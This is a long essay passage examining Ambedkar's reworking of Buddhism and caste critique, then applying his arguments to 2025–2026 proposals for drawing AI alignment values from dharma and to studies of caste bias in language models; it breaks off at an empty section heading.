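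Many of these vows are rules by Ambedkar's 1936 definition. A promise not to make offerings to ancestors specifies exactly what a convert must not do, whatever her reasons for wanting to do it. The belief in equality is a principle, because a convert has to work out for herself what it requires.

When Ambedkar gave lay people a ceremony and vows at Nagpur, he also departed from the distinction between monks and lay people in *The Buddha and His Dhamma*. He wrote there that the five basic precepts, such as not killing and not stealing, are vows for monks, who incur a penalty if they break them. For lay people, he wrote, the precepts are voluntary, and nobody needs a ceremony to become a lay follower.

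In *Ambedkar and the Buddha's Saṅgha*, Loftus (2021) explains that Ambedkar introduced vows to bind lay converts to Buddhism. Ambedkar thought the lack of a lay initiation had helped destroy Buddhism in India, because lay people moved from one religion to another or followed several at once. Round Table India likewise describes the purpose of the vows as a complete break with Hinduism. A convert who kept hiring Brahmins for funerals would still be paying men who regarded him as impure.

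This is a good reason for having some rules, and the vows avoid the worst features of Manu's because they are the same for everyone, no king enforces them, and each convert agrees to them. But a person who repeats a vow alongside several hundred thousand other people, at the request of a leader he reveres, may not have thought much about it. The seventh vow also forbids any practice "against and different from Buddha's Dhamma". A convert who later wanted to revise Ambedkar's version would have to argue that the revision was what the Buddha had really meant, which is how Hindu commentators had defended their own changes.

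The vows still cause political controversy. Vincent (2022), in *BR Ambedkar's oaths 66 years ago rile New India*, reports that a Delhi minister, Rajendra Pal Gautam, resigned amid a dispute over them. Leaders of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, regularly visit the monument at Nagpur, where a pillar displays all twenty-two vows.

### Whether the result is Buddhism

Many Buddhists would not recognise Navayana as their religion. A reviewer in *Maha Bodhi*, the journal that had published Ambedkar's 1950 essay, thought *The Buddha and His Dhamma* would have been better titled *Ambedkar and His Dhamma*.

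Loftus observes that Western scholars usually caution that Ambedkar's Buddhism is new. They compare it with a Buddhism of meditation and personal liberation that owes much to Western tastes. He points to modern reformers in Sri Lanka and Thailand with similar ideas about monks, and shows that Ambedkar kept a place for training the mind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks social service is foreign to Buddhism. It does not address Ambedkar's departure from the doctrines of past karma and rebirth, which Buddhists have taught across Asia for some two thousand years.

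If the Buddha allowed his followers to change his teaching, Ambedkar could simply have dropped the doctrine of past karma and said so. Instead he usually claimed that the Buddha had never taught it, a claim that needs historical evidence. *From the Pali Turn to The Buddha and His Dhamma* (Ahsan, 2026) describes him as a philologist who studied an old religion in order to build a "new" one on it. That seems to describe what he did accurately, but he presented much of the new religion as a restoration of the old one.

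His tests are also open to a charge of circularity:

1. The Buddha was rational and cared about human welfare.
2. Irrational or useless teachings in the scriptures are therefore not his.
3. Without those teachings, the scriptures show a rational Buddha who cared about human welfare.

Historians sometimes use a person's known character to judge a doubtful detail. If hundreds of reliable letters by the same author are sensible, an irrational one might well be a forgery. But historians need to learn the person's character from evidence they have not already sorted by the same test, and they must drop the inference when other evidence outweighs it.

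In one essay, Ambedkar argued that monks had added a passage to the Mahaparinibbana Sutta in which Ananda asks how monks should behave towards women and the Buddha tells him not to look at them. The passage is missing from a Chinese version of the sutta, and other suttas repeat much of the same text without these lines. A few verses after the passage, the Buddha praises Ananda because women are delighted to hear him preach. After the Buddha died, a council of monks accused Ananda of letting women be the first to salute the body, which he would hardly have done if the Buddha had just told him to avoid them.

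Any of this evidence could have gone against Ambedkar, which makes it much better than his case on karma. But he had relied on the same sutta to show that the Buddha refused to claim infallibility. If monks tampered with what it says about women, he needed some reason to trust the passage that suited him.

The standard itself raises a similar problem, because it may have come from Buddhism. In a remark that the editors of his writings reprint, Ambedkar denied borrowing liberty, equality and fraternity from the French Revolution and said he had derived them "from the teachings of my Master, the Buddha". If so, it is no surprise that Buddhism was the only religion to pass. His 1950 comparison is fairer if he took the standard from elsewhere, as *Philosophy of Hinduism* suggests, and then found that Buddhism met it.

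The charge of circularity is less serious for Navayana as a set of values. A person choosing what to live by may keep the teachings that pass a moral test and discard the others, whoever first taught them. He then has to defend the test on its merits, because appealing to the Buddha's authority no longer adds support. Ambedkar's arguments for equality do not depend on what the Buddha said, so he could have been more candid about his changes without weakening those arguments.

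### Caste in Buddhist countries

Buddhism has not always kept caste out. In Sri Lanka, the largest monastic order has long ordained mainly men from the highest-ranking caste, the landowning Goyigama. The doctrine that all people are equal did not prevent this even among monks, who were supposed to set an example.

Santosh Raut, whose article opens CASTE's *Calls for Epistemic Liberation* (2026), argues that Buddhist philosophy undermines the basis of caste. Buddhists see a person as changing processes with no fixed essence, so nobody can be a Brahmin or a Shudra by nature. Belief in an eternal self with a fixed nature, by contrast, makes a ranking of those natures look permanent. Raut finds this Buddhist view in Ambedkar's statements that "being is becoming" and that caste is "a state of the mind".

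The argument works well against Manu, who called servitude innate in the Shudra. It is weaker against the Upanishads, which teach that the self is the same in everyone, so the eternal self alone gives no reason to rank people. Someone who believes that everything changes can also still rank people as they are now. Sri Lankan monks, for example, reject the eternal self, but some still ordain by caste.

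Raut also argues that caste ranks people's supposed capacity for knowledge as well as their work, so a Shudra counts as unable to understand scripture. Raut calls this "epistemic caste" and sees the conversion as excluded people reclaiming the right to interpret. This fits the law books, where Manu reserved his text for people with the proper rites. A Mahar who converted at Nagpur gained a scripture that nobody could forbid him to read. It is less certain how freely he could interpret it, since Ambedkar had already settled the main questions.

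Ambedkar did not think doctrine was enough. He wrote that people will pursue an ideal only if they have seen it working, and that the Buddha founded the sangha as "a model of a society" that put his ideal into practice. People of any caste can join. A Brahmin has his status by birth and keeps it whatever he does, whereas a monk has to join the sangha and can be expelled. A monk owns no property, so he has no wealth to protect when he gives advice. Ambedkar wrote that a monk who does not care about other people's suffering "is not at all a Bhikkhu" (the Pali word for a monk).

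Loftus considers this community the centre of Ambedkar's Buddhism and the way he hoped to change society. He also shows that Ambedkar wanted women to participate fully and lay people to belong. Such a community could provide the shared life that Ambedkar thought brotherly feeling depends on.

But Loftus describes how the sangha was meant to work, and Ambedkar knew that the existing sangha fell far short of this. In 1950 he called the existing sangha "a huge army of idlers" and wanted fewer, better-educated monks, on the model of the Jesuits. Expelling bad monks does not help if the order itself practises caste, but a reformer in Sri Lanka can at least quote the Buddha against monks who do so.

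### What became of the converts

India's 2011 census counted about 8.4 million Buddhists, or 0.7% of the population. More than three quarters lived in Maharashtra, the state that includes Nagpur and Mahad. More than half a century after Ambedkar left Hinduism for Buddhism, the great majority of Dalits had not followed him.

Among people aged seven and over, 81% of Buddhists could read and write, compared with 73% of all Indians and 66% of the Scheduled Castes. Literacy in Maharashtra as a whole was about 82%, so much of the Buddhists' lead over other Indians may come from where they live. Many Mahars had also moved to towns and sent their children to school under Ambedkar's leadership before 1956. The census total includes old Buddhist communities in the Himalayas as well as converts. It may also miss some converts, who had a reason to go on calling themselves Hindus because Buddhists could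 not claim the benefits reserved for Scheduled Castes until 1990.

Deshpande's unfinished comparison of Dalits who left Hinduism with those who stayed cannot settle the matter either. A convincing study would follow similar families, starting before some of them converted.

Literacy is also weak evidence of whether converts adopted the values. The Pew Research Center's 2021 report on religion in India found that about a third of Buddhists did not believe in God. Since nearly everyone in India does, this suggests that Ambedkar's teaching had an effect. But most Buddhists had kept a belief that Ambedkar's Buddha considers "the most dangerous thing". In the same survey, nearly nine in ten Buddhists identified as members of the Scheduled Castes, so a man in Maharashtra who calls himself a Buddhist to escape his caste may reveal it to anyone who knows the local history.

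Loftus notes with some regret that social scientists have often treated the conversion as a political move. Shaheen and Edelglass, marking its seventieth anniversary, describe later conversions as "a form of protest and resistance", but also discuss how Ambedkar understood Buddhism as a path to collective freedom. He would probably have rejected a choice between politics and religion, since he defined dhamma as right relations between people in every part of life. A convert may join mainly to protest and still raise children who have never thought of themselves as polluted, a change that census and literacy figures would not record.

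## Proposals to draw AI values from dharma

Ambedkar turned an old tradition into a set of values for modern people, and some engineers and religious writers now want to do something similar with dharma for artificial intelligence (AI). A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. That text contains cruelty and bad advice as well as good sense, so developers train the model further to follow values they have chosen, which they call alignment. Some companies have turned to religion for help with this, according to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion* (2026).

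### Varshney's objection to universal values

Varshney, an engineer at IBM Research, has made the most detailed case for drawing AI values from dharma. He argues that AI companies treat their own values as right for everyone, much as colonial powers did when they changed the moral beliefs of the people they ruled.

Many companies keep their models closed, so a hospital or school can pay to use such a model but cannot retrain it on its own values.

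Varshney also objects that AI companies' instructions are meant to apply everywhere. Companies ask for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, and he replies, "Helpful to whom?" Anthropic trained its model Claude on a written list of principles drawn partly from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Varshney considers another example of Western universalism. He adds that workers who rate a model's answers can lose their pay if they apply their own values instead of the company's.

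The last complaint is that companies state values as explicit instructions, while Hindus have mostly taught morality through stories, painting and dance. A father in a dilemma over his son, for example, might think of a father and son in the epics who faced something similar.

Varshney thinks Hinduism suits AI alignment better than any other religion he knows of, because it is "open-source", like software that anyone may copy and change. In his account, the Vedas are the core program, and later texts extend, revise or contradict them. He cites Rigveda 1.164.46, which he takes to mean that there are many wise ways to reach one truth, and Gita 18.63, where Krishna lets Arjuna decide for himself.

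Varshney builds on the Hindu idea of particular dharma, which he ties to "station, reputation, skill, family, relationships" and other aspects of context. A soldier may believe in not harming and still kill enemies in battle. A doctor may believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to spare him a shock. Varshney thinks that existing lists of AI harms cover the common duties but leave out harms that depend on context.

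He considers the objection that models without fixed values might be dangerous or have no notion of right and wrong. He cites an argument that open models add very little risk, and calls such worries "paternalistic".

### Weight sets, a library and a selector

Varshney's design starts with an open model and works as follows:

1. A community supplies its values, as stories and images as well as rules.
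2. Engineers turn these into training material.
3. They use it to train a small set of additional weights for the model.
4. A shared library stores the set, where other people can use it or revise it.
5. When someone sends the model a request, a selector chooses which sets to apply.

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. A large model has billions of them, and few communities could afford to retrain them all. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones.

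Suppose one of the model's tables of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can produce an adjustment of the same size by multiplying two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Only the 65,536 numbers in these two tables need training, about 0.4% as many as in the original. When the model answers a question, the program adds the adjustment to the original table. It can remove the adjustment afterwards, or combine several, so a single model can follow different values for different users.

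The selector is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns from feedback which choice works best in each situation. It receives the user's request and a description of the social setting, then chooses a set of weights. In a hospital, for example, it might choose weights that let the model soften bad news for a frightened patient, and in a court, weights that require the plain facts. Each set of weights represents a particular dharma, so the selector's choice determines whose dharma applies.

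Varshney presents this as a plan and reports no tests of it. Researchers had used such a selector in earlier work on alignment, but not with a language model. An open library for LoRA sets existed but had not become popular. He leaves open how engineers would extract values from a story or a dance, and how anyone would test for harms that arise only in one community. He notes that the doctrine of karma does not help with testing, because the texts seldom explain how karma is tallied.

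He also expects communities to be unsure of their values, and recommends *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. If the values in different sets conflict, he suggests another kind of bandit algorithm could help choose between them.

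### What Varshney writes about caste

Varshney discusses caste in a short passage on criticism of Hinduism. He reports the view that people should ignore Hindu moral philosophy because of the oppression of Dalits and tribal groups and because of "patriarchal treatises such as the Manusmṛti". He also mentions the charge that liberal Hindus do social justice a disservice by describing Hinduism as pure and tolerant, and he admits that his own account could be read that way.

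Varshney answers by quoting a writer named Siddhartha, who holds that "caste and gender can today be separated from Hinduism" and that giving up the whole tradition would discard the good with the bad. Varshney does not specify which texts or duties the separation would remove. In a footnote he adds that some people consider a rigid caste system a colonial construction, and cites Dirks. He also distances himself from Hindu nationalists, who he thinks have misused both Hinduism and the language of decolonisation.

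Varshney mentions Ambedkar once, as "a champion for the rights of Dalits" who wrote critical readings of scriptures such as the Gita. Varshney cites him to show how freely Hindus have argued about their scriptures, but does not describe his arguments.

Varshney also tells a story that bears on caste, though he uses it for another purpose. In the Mahabharata, the royal archery teacher Drona refuses to teach a tribal youth named Ekalavya. Ekalavya makes a statue of Drona, practises in front of it and becomes the best archer in the world. Drona then demands Ekalavya's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney compares the thumb to the high cost of computing, which can stop communities from using knowledge that is supposedly open to them, and concludes that alignment tools must be cheap. He leaves out the epic's reason for Drona's refusal, which is that Ekalavya is the son of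 a Nishada, one of the groups that Manu explained as the offspring of mixed unions.

### ArGen and the medical assistant

*ArGen* (Madan, 2025) describes a system used to train a model on principles from Hindu ethics. The model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is small and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Madan trained it to be a medical assistant called MedGuide-AI, which gives general health information and leaves diagnosis and prescription to professionals.

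The assistant has three principles, and Madan traces the first two to texts such as the Bhagavad Gita:

- *Ahimsa* means that a reply should do no harm. A reply can fail this test by giving dangerous advice or by not sending someone to a doctor.
- *Dharma* means that the assistant should stay within its scope, which is general medical information.
- *Helpfulness* is the average of four scores, for clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy.

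For training, Madan used Google's Gemini model to write about 6,000 questions in the voice of ordinary patients. Some questions deliberately include off-topic material. In one of the paper's examples, a person with a persistent cough also wants advice about a phone plan.

The model writes six replies to each question. Gemini then scores every reply on the three principles, and the program combines the scores:

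total = scope factor × (0.4 × dharma + 0.3 × ahimsa + 0.3 × helpfulness) + severity penalty

The scope factor is 1 if the reply stays within the assistant's scope, 0 if it strays badly, and in between for a moderate lapse. The severity penalty is −0.5 for a minor violation, −1 for a major one, and 0 otherwise. Another passage in the paper gives different weights, 0.4 for ahimsa and 0.3 for dharma, but only the weights in the formula above reproduce the combined scores that Madan reports.

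For example, a reply that deals with the cough and politely declines to discuss phones might score 1.0 for dharma, 0.8 for ahimsa and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.85. A reply that answers both questions might score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Its total would be 0.59, but the scope factor reduces it to zero, and a major severity penalty would lower it to −1. The person asking might well have preferred the second reply.

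The program then changes the model using Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply's score with the average for its group of six. If the average here is 0.50, the first reply is 0.35 above it and the second, without the severity penalty, is 0.50 below. The program adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the first more likely and replies like the second less likely, by an amount that depends on the gap. It also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself, so that training for a higher score does not damage its general ability.

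### What the 70.9% measures

Madan reports a 70.9% improvement in "domain-scope adherence", the dharma score, over the same Llama model before this training. Both versions answered 100 difficult medical questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken no part in the training, judged the answers. Madan also had Gemini judge them.

| Average score | Claude, before | Claude, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
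|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma | 0.564 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.906 |
| Ahimsa | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.902 |
| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.748 |
| Combined | 0.636 | 0.795 | 0.637 | 0.857 |

The score rose from 0.564 to 0.964, a relative improvement of 70.9%. The share of answers that clearly strayed out of scope fell from 34% to 4%. These results come from the best of 15 saved versions of the trained model, so they show what the method can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

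Helpfulness fell by 7.4% in Claude's scores but rose by 7.8% in Gemini's, which had guided the training. Madan considers the fall a reasonable tradeoff for safety and staying in scope. Another saved version lost almost no helpfulness in Claude's scores, but its combined score was lower, at 0.765.

Madan also tried 25 questions designed to make the assistant break its rules. The original model went out of scope on 44% of them and the trained one on 16%. In another experiment, Madan removed the explicit scope penalties and kept only Gemini's scores. The dharma score hardly changed, so the model seems to have learned its limits mostly from Gemini's scores.

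Madan calls the work a proof of concept and claims no authority to define "Dharmic AI". Madan grew up with these traditions in India but has no academic training in religion or philosophy, and thinks that a real product should take its principles from a formal process involving the communities concerned. Madan also acknowledges that the tests used single questions, so they would miss harms that develop over a long conversation, and that the model may have learned to react to certain keywords without grasping any idea of duty. AI judges tend to mark down expressions of doubt that the ahimsa principle is supposed to encourage, such as a reminder that the assistant is not a doctor.

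Madan does not mention caste when describing the principles, the training questions or the ethical risks. The method does not depend on dharma, and Madan suggests it could also train a tutor on Confucian ethics or a financial assistant on disclosure rules. The paper also mentions the Susiddha AI Project, which explores whether AI systems could take their goals from the *purusharthas*, the aims of human life in Hindu thought.

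### An Indonesian framework that uses the Manusmriti

Varshney mentions the Manusmriti only as something critics object to, and Madan relies on the Gita. Danika and Wiranata (2025), in *AI dan Konsep Dharma* ("AI and the Concept of Dharma"), use the Manusmriti as a source of ethics, along with the Gita and the Upanishads. They work at a Hindu institute in Palangka Raya, in Indonesian Borneo. The paper also draws on interviews with Hindu religious leaders and AI experts in Yogyakarta and Bali, though at one point it calls the interview results a "simulation".

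Danika and Wiranata's framework is for people rather than software, and they want it to inform Indonesian technology policy and university courses. Dharma here is mainly *svadharma*, the duty that goes with a person's role, so designers, policymakers and users each have their own duties. In the Gita (3.35), Krishna says it is better to do one's own dharma imperfectly than another's well. Danika and Wiranata take this to mean that developers should fit AI to the values of the society that will use it instead of importing foreign ones.

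They combine svadharma with ahimsa, which they extend to unintended harm. A recruitment system would violate ahimsa if it ignored social, gender or cultural bias, or failed to respect differences of language and social status. They add right intention, which they find in Krishna's advice to act sincerely without attachment to the result. They also take the unity of the self with brahman from the Upanishads, and conclude that people should use AI aware of how everything is connected.

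Danika and Wiranata take from the eighth chapter of the Manusmriti the principle that a king must act according to dharma and not for his own benefit. They apply it to AI, which they regard as a new form of power. They also cite verse 6.92 in support of avoiding violence in thought, word and deed, and quote verse 1.108 as saying that dharma is the root of welfare.

The last two citations do not match Bühler's translation, the one listed in the paper's bibliography. In that translation, verse 6.92 lists ten virtues, including forgiveness, truthfulness and freedom from anger, but non-violence is not among them. In 1.108, Manu tells a twice-born man to follow the rule of conduct taught in scripture and tradition. The eighth chapter does give kings a duty to rule by dharma, but it also prescribes fines graded by rank, and punishment with hot oil for a Shudra who lectures Brahmins.

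Danika and Wiranata do not discuss caste. They refer approvingly to D. P. Ghosh's 2024 work "Chatur-Varna in the AI era" (*chatur-varna* means the four varnas). They describe it as a model of cooperation between humans and machines based on the Gita, and do not comment on its use of varna.

### The public case in 2026

During 2026, Indian newspapers and magazines carried a more general argument for dharma, which starts from the claim that technology gives people power but no guidance on how to use it. Hindustan Times' *The spiritual crisis of our age* (2026) makes this argument and says the future depends on consciousness, dharma and responsibility. *Significance of Sanatan Dharma in Digital Era* (2026), published in Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement, applies the argument to AI and says the people who build and deploy it have a duty to be responsible and transparent.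 Its author, Pankaj Jayswal, compares AI to *yajna*, the Vedic sacrifice. He argues that AI should improve the welfare of all, just as the sacrifice keeps the cosmos in balance.

Religious and academic figures said similar things in the autumn. Shrinivasa Varakhedi, head of the Central Sanskrit University, said at an awards ceremony that AI must remain a tool and that "India's civilisational wisdom and human values" should guide it (The Hitavada, *AI must not overshadow human values*, 2026). The monk Swami Sarvapriyananda argued that AI lacks consciousness and called for ancient wisdom to guide its development (Mohan, *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications*, 2026).

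The idea also has official support. In a speech published by the Indian Institute of Public Administration, the head of the government's AI Mission described AI as "a manifestation of the eternal principle of Dharma". His theme was a Sanskrit prayer that all beings may be happy and free from illness.

Ranjan (2026), in *The Last Face In The Queue*, writes that India has "older words" for what AI companies call alignment, and looks for them well beyond the Hindu scriptures. He names the rock edicts of Ashoka, the ancient emperor who became a Buddhist, and a *sarna*, a sacred grove of tribal people in the state of Jharkhand. He also names the Indian constitution, whose drafting committee Ambedkar chaired, and Gandhi's "talisman", his advice to recall the face of the poorest person one has seen and ask whether an action will help him.

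Kumar (2026), in *The Karmayogi in the age of AI*, wants civil servants to use AI in the spirit of the Gita's *karmayogi*, someone who does his duty without attachment to the reward. He also wants them to remain answerable for AI's decisions, because a citizen whose application fails deserves a better explanation than "the algorithm said so". He compares government to a computer with the constitution as its hardware, and warns that a system trained on records of past exclusion will keep excluding people.

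Most of these writers assign the duties to human beings, but an earlier essay, Open Magazine's *For Dharmic Robots*, also assigns some to the machine. It asks what the dharma of a self-driving car would be, and whether the car should value its passengers above pedestrians. The essay treats dharma as a duty to preserve all life, which is closer to a universal rule than to Varshney's particular dharma, and compares it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. It adds that a robot with intelligence, self-awareness and free will would also have its own *swadharma* (another spelling of svadharma). The essay warns that a machine might learn from its data that some people's lives are worth less than others', giving Cambodians as an example, but does not mention caste.

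An article on the website The Rise describes "Gita-inspired Needonomics", a framework that combines the Gita's ideal of duty without attachment with outside regulation of AI. The article blames "rigid interpretations of Dharma-Shastra traditions" for the caste restrictions that still affect marriage, and favors the Upanishads as more humane and inclusive.

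## What Ambedkar's arguments require of these proposals

Most of these proposals leave caste out. Ambedkar wrote nothing about machines that follow chosen values, but a designer can turn his arguments into questions:

1. By what standard did you keep some texts and drop others, and does dharma supply that standard?
2. Does any duty or permission depend on a person's birth?
3. Can the people whom the values bind challenge and change them?
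4. Who chose the values?
5. How does the finished system treat people of different castes?

Some of these questions are closer to Ambedkar's arguments than others. He asked what standard to use before he judged Hinduism, and he complained that a Hindu could not reject a scriptural rule for being unjust. The delegates at Mahad resolved that law needs the consent of the people. He attacked human duties that depend on birth, but extending that attack to a program that decides which values to apply to whom is an inference. The question about the finished system goes furthest beyond what he argued. He told reformers that how people understood the shastras mattered more than what a scholar could find in them. The nearest equivalent for a machine is that its behavior matters more than what its designers wrote down.

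### The standard for choosing texts

Varshney borrows a comparison from the writer Shashi Tharoor, who likens Hindu thought to a library "in which no book ever goes out of print". Varshney means it as praise and wants the shared collection of weight sets to work the same way. Ambedkar would have seen a problem, because such a library also keeps the Manusmriti in print. Someone could train a set of weights on Manu's rules about who may teach whom, and nothing in the design would keep it out of the collection.

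The closest Varshney comes to a standard is reflective equilibrium, a fit between a community's principles and its judgements. But the high-caste villagers of Indore could have passed that test, because their belief in caste duty fit well with their judgement that Balais should not wear gold-lace turbans.

Varshney quotes a writer who would like to separate caste from Hinduism. Anyone who tries this has to decide which parts are caste, and he can't settle that from the texts, because they contain both the duty not to harm and the duty of a Shudra to serve. In the tradition, caste duties usually prevailed over duties common to everyone, though a defender could find a standard in a saying in the Mahabharata that ahimsa is the highest dharma. A designer who puts the common duties first may be right, but he should state and defend that choice.

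Danika and Wiranata face the same difficulty with the eighth chapter of the Manusmriti. They keep the king's duty but not the graded fines. Almost everyone would approve of that selection, but Danika and Wiranata do not explain it.

### Roles that come with birth and roles that come with a task

Varshney's particular dharma depends on station and family as well as skill, which could bring rank back in without anyone intending it. Suppose two young women in the same town, one from a family of street sweepers and the other from a family of teachers, ask an assistant whether to leave home for college. The selector chooses a set of weights based on each woman's social setting. It has learned from feedback, some of it from local employers who need sweepers, that people in the first woman's setting respond well to advice about supporting their parents. Even if none of the training material mentions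 caste, the assistant therefore encourages the teacher's daughter to go and the sweeper's daughter to stay.

Varshney's examples are a soldier and a doctor, and most people accept that those jobs carry special duties. A designer could keep such duties and still exclude those that depend on rank by asking whether a duty would change if the person had been born into a different family. This test would allow a duty to look after one's parents, which binds a Brahmin's child and a sweeper's child alike, but not a duty to follow one's parents' trade, which would change with the family.

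Madan uses "dharma" for an assistant's duty to stay within medical information. This duty only superficially resembles Manu's rule that nobody may take the work of a higher rank. Madan gave the program its task and could give it a different one. Manu's rule sacrificed a Shudra's own abilities and wishes to other people's advantage, but nobody has shown that a small medical chatbot has any wish to discuss other subjects. Varshney avoids the word *svadharma*, one's own duty, partly because using it would treat a language model too much like a person.

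Danika and Wiranata do speak of svadharma, but for designers, policymakers and users, who are people in roles they can leave. They need to clarify what they mean by a recruitment system that respects differences of social status, since this could mean treating a sweeper's son fairly regardless of his status or treating him according to it.

### Who may change the values, and who chose them

Varshney's plan is more open to challenge than most. He wants communities to be free to revise their weight sets and outsiders to be able to see them. Ambedkar might also have liked that the rules in Madan's system are written in readable code, which an auditor can inspect, a developer can amend, and nobody will treat as revelation. However, the model seems to have learned its limits mainly from Gemini's scores, which are much harder to inspect. A patient who dislikes the assistant's idea of its duty can't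 change the code or the scores.

Varshney wants marginalised people especially to help supply the values. He grew up in the United States and admits that his Hinduism is "stuck around 1970", when his parents left India, and he compares it to the nostalgic kind that critics complain about. But he does not explain what happens when members of a community disagree. The villagers and the Balais lived in the same places, and the villagers could easily have produced a list of local values. Someone has to decide whether that list or the Balais' objections to it go into the training material.

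Pardeep Singh Attri, who teaches strategy at the University of Bath, makes the same point about Indian start-ups in ThePrint's *Faith-tech wears the mask of decolonisation. It's Brahminical revival*. He criticises companies that sell daily Gita verses or live views of temples, and founders who cite the purusharthas, the aims of life that the Susiddha project wants to give to AI. They say they are recovering India's own heritage from colonial neglect. Attri asks whose heritage it is, arguing that the Vedas, the Upanishads and the Gita belong to upper-caste traditions that Dalits experienced as "instruments of exclusion". He cites Ambedkar for the view that the Gita's svadharma endorses caste.

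Attri also disputes some founders' claim that the old scriptures were a commons nobody owned, arguing that upper-caste families guarded them with ritual bans instead of copyright. This is a good answer to Varshney's description of Hinduism as open-source, since Manu restricted even the study of his own book. Attri further expects a "double exclusion" of Dalit founders, who already lack the family networks that bring in capital and will fall further behind if investors and temple authorities start to mix. A project that asks religious scholars to supply values for an AI system could exclude Dalits in much the same way.

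Attri overstates the case when he treats all these texts alike, because the Gita is part of an epic and even Shankara let Shudras learn from the epics. A reader objected beneath the article that putting scripture on everyone's phone is the opposite of exclusion. Phones do widen access, which would have mattered a great deal to a Shudra in Manu's time, but wider access does not address what the texts teach. Attri accepts that Hindu philosophy has a place in thinking about business, and asks whether investors would be as patient with a company inspired by Jotiba Phule as with one inspired by the Upanishads.

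### What models have already learned about caste

A designer could answer all these questions about texts well and still produce a system that treats a Dalit worse than a Brahmin. A language model learns about India from what people have written. If the chosen values do not address caste, Varshney's small sets of added weights may not change the associations with caste that the model has already learned.

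Some of the evidence comes from single cases. When the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application, it changed his surname, which signals a Dalit background, to Sharma, which signals high caste (Christopher, *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, *MIT Technology Review*, 2025). In the same investigation, three of the first ten images that OpenAI's video generator Sora produced for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, according to *Why AI Caste bias is more Dangerous than you think*.

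*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames such as Sharma, and none chose a Dalit surname. Asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent work of clearing human waste by hand, Grok offered "Ramesh Valmiki", a surname linked to communities forced into this work. Gemini and Claude gave more neutral names. Gemini also removed the word "Dalit" from the professional biography of a man who had used it to describe himself, while Grok usually kept it. Gemini made an entrepreneur called Kamble the founder of a packaging company that helped marginalised women, and one called Sharma the founder of a health-technology company with venture capital. The audit gives no counts, so readers can't tell how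 often the models respond in these ways.

GPT-4 shows a similar pattern in fiction. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the castes in GPT-4's stories with the population of each Indian state. Castes outside the official disadvantaged categories were overrepresented by 23 percentage points in Tamil Nadu and 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for more diversity helped in some states but not others.

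In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) measured such associations more carefully in 11 models. They gave each model a short passage about two people and a question that the passage did not answer, such as which of them was the criminal, so the correct reply was that nobody can tell. One version of the passage named each person's group, and another only hinted at it, for example by saying that one person wore a *janeu*, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. Their bias score is 0 for a model with no preference and 1 for a model that always picks the stereotype. A model would score 0.6 if it named someone in 80% of cases and followed the stereotype in seven out of eight of those.

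With hints alone, the eight open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for wealth and poverty, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 for caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When Vedula and colleagues added instructions about fairness and five worked examples, the open-weight models' scores for gender, region, religion and wealth fell to 0.04 or less, but their caste score was still 0.23. The caste hints rest on the judgement of only ten Indian annotators. Still, the large gap between caste and the other categories suggests that a general instruction to be fair will do less for Dalits than for most other groups.

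A model's stereotypes do not always affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a model may associate a surname with elite universities without favouring that surname in later decisions. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) point out in *RupeeBias* that many of the Indian benchmarks, including DECASTE, measure stereotypes rather than whether similar people receive different advice.

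Studies of AI models' hiring decisions have reached different results. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias from surnames associated with protected castes. They cite another study that swapped names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. But they also cite Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, who found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

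The reason may be that a résumé contains many details about the applicant, so the model has less to infer. Similarly, Vedula and colleagues found that caste bias nearly disappeared when the passage contained the answer. If this explanation is right, the risk is greatest when people give few details about themselves, as many do when they ask a chatbot for advice.

Nair and colleagues wrote 39,150 requests in which imaginary technology workers asked for advice about salaries, raises and prices, changing only one detail at a time, such as the person's caste. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the figures for matched requests differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the gap between advising one graduate to expect 900,000 rupees a year and another 1,100,000. The average covers changes to religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural home as well as caste. It also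 leaves out the direction of each gap, so it includes differences that don't consistently favour any group.

Models rank castes most clearly when they judge marriages. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took real profiles from a matrimonial website, varied the caste and income, and asked five families of models to rate matches from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than others. Scores fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits lost further points. But the models had to rate social acceptance, among other things, and many Indian families do object to marriages between castes, so a low score may accurately describe prejudice. When a matchmaking service uses the score to decide whose profile a user sees, the score becomes more like a command, much as a custom did when Manu told the king to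 enforce it.

### A test with two surnames

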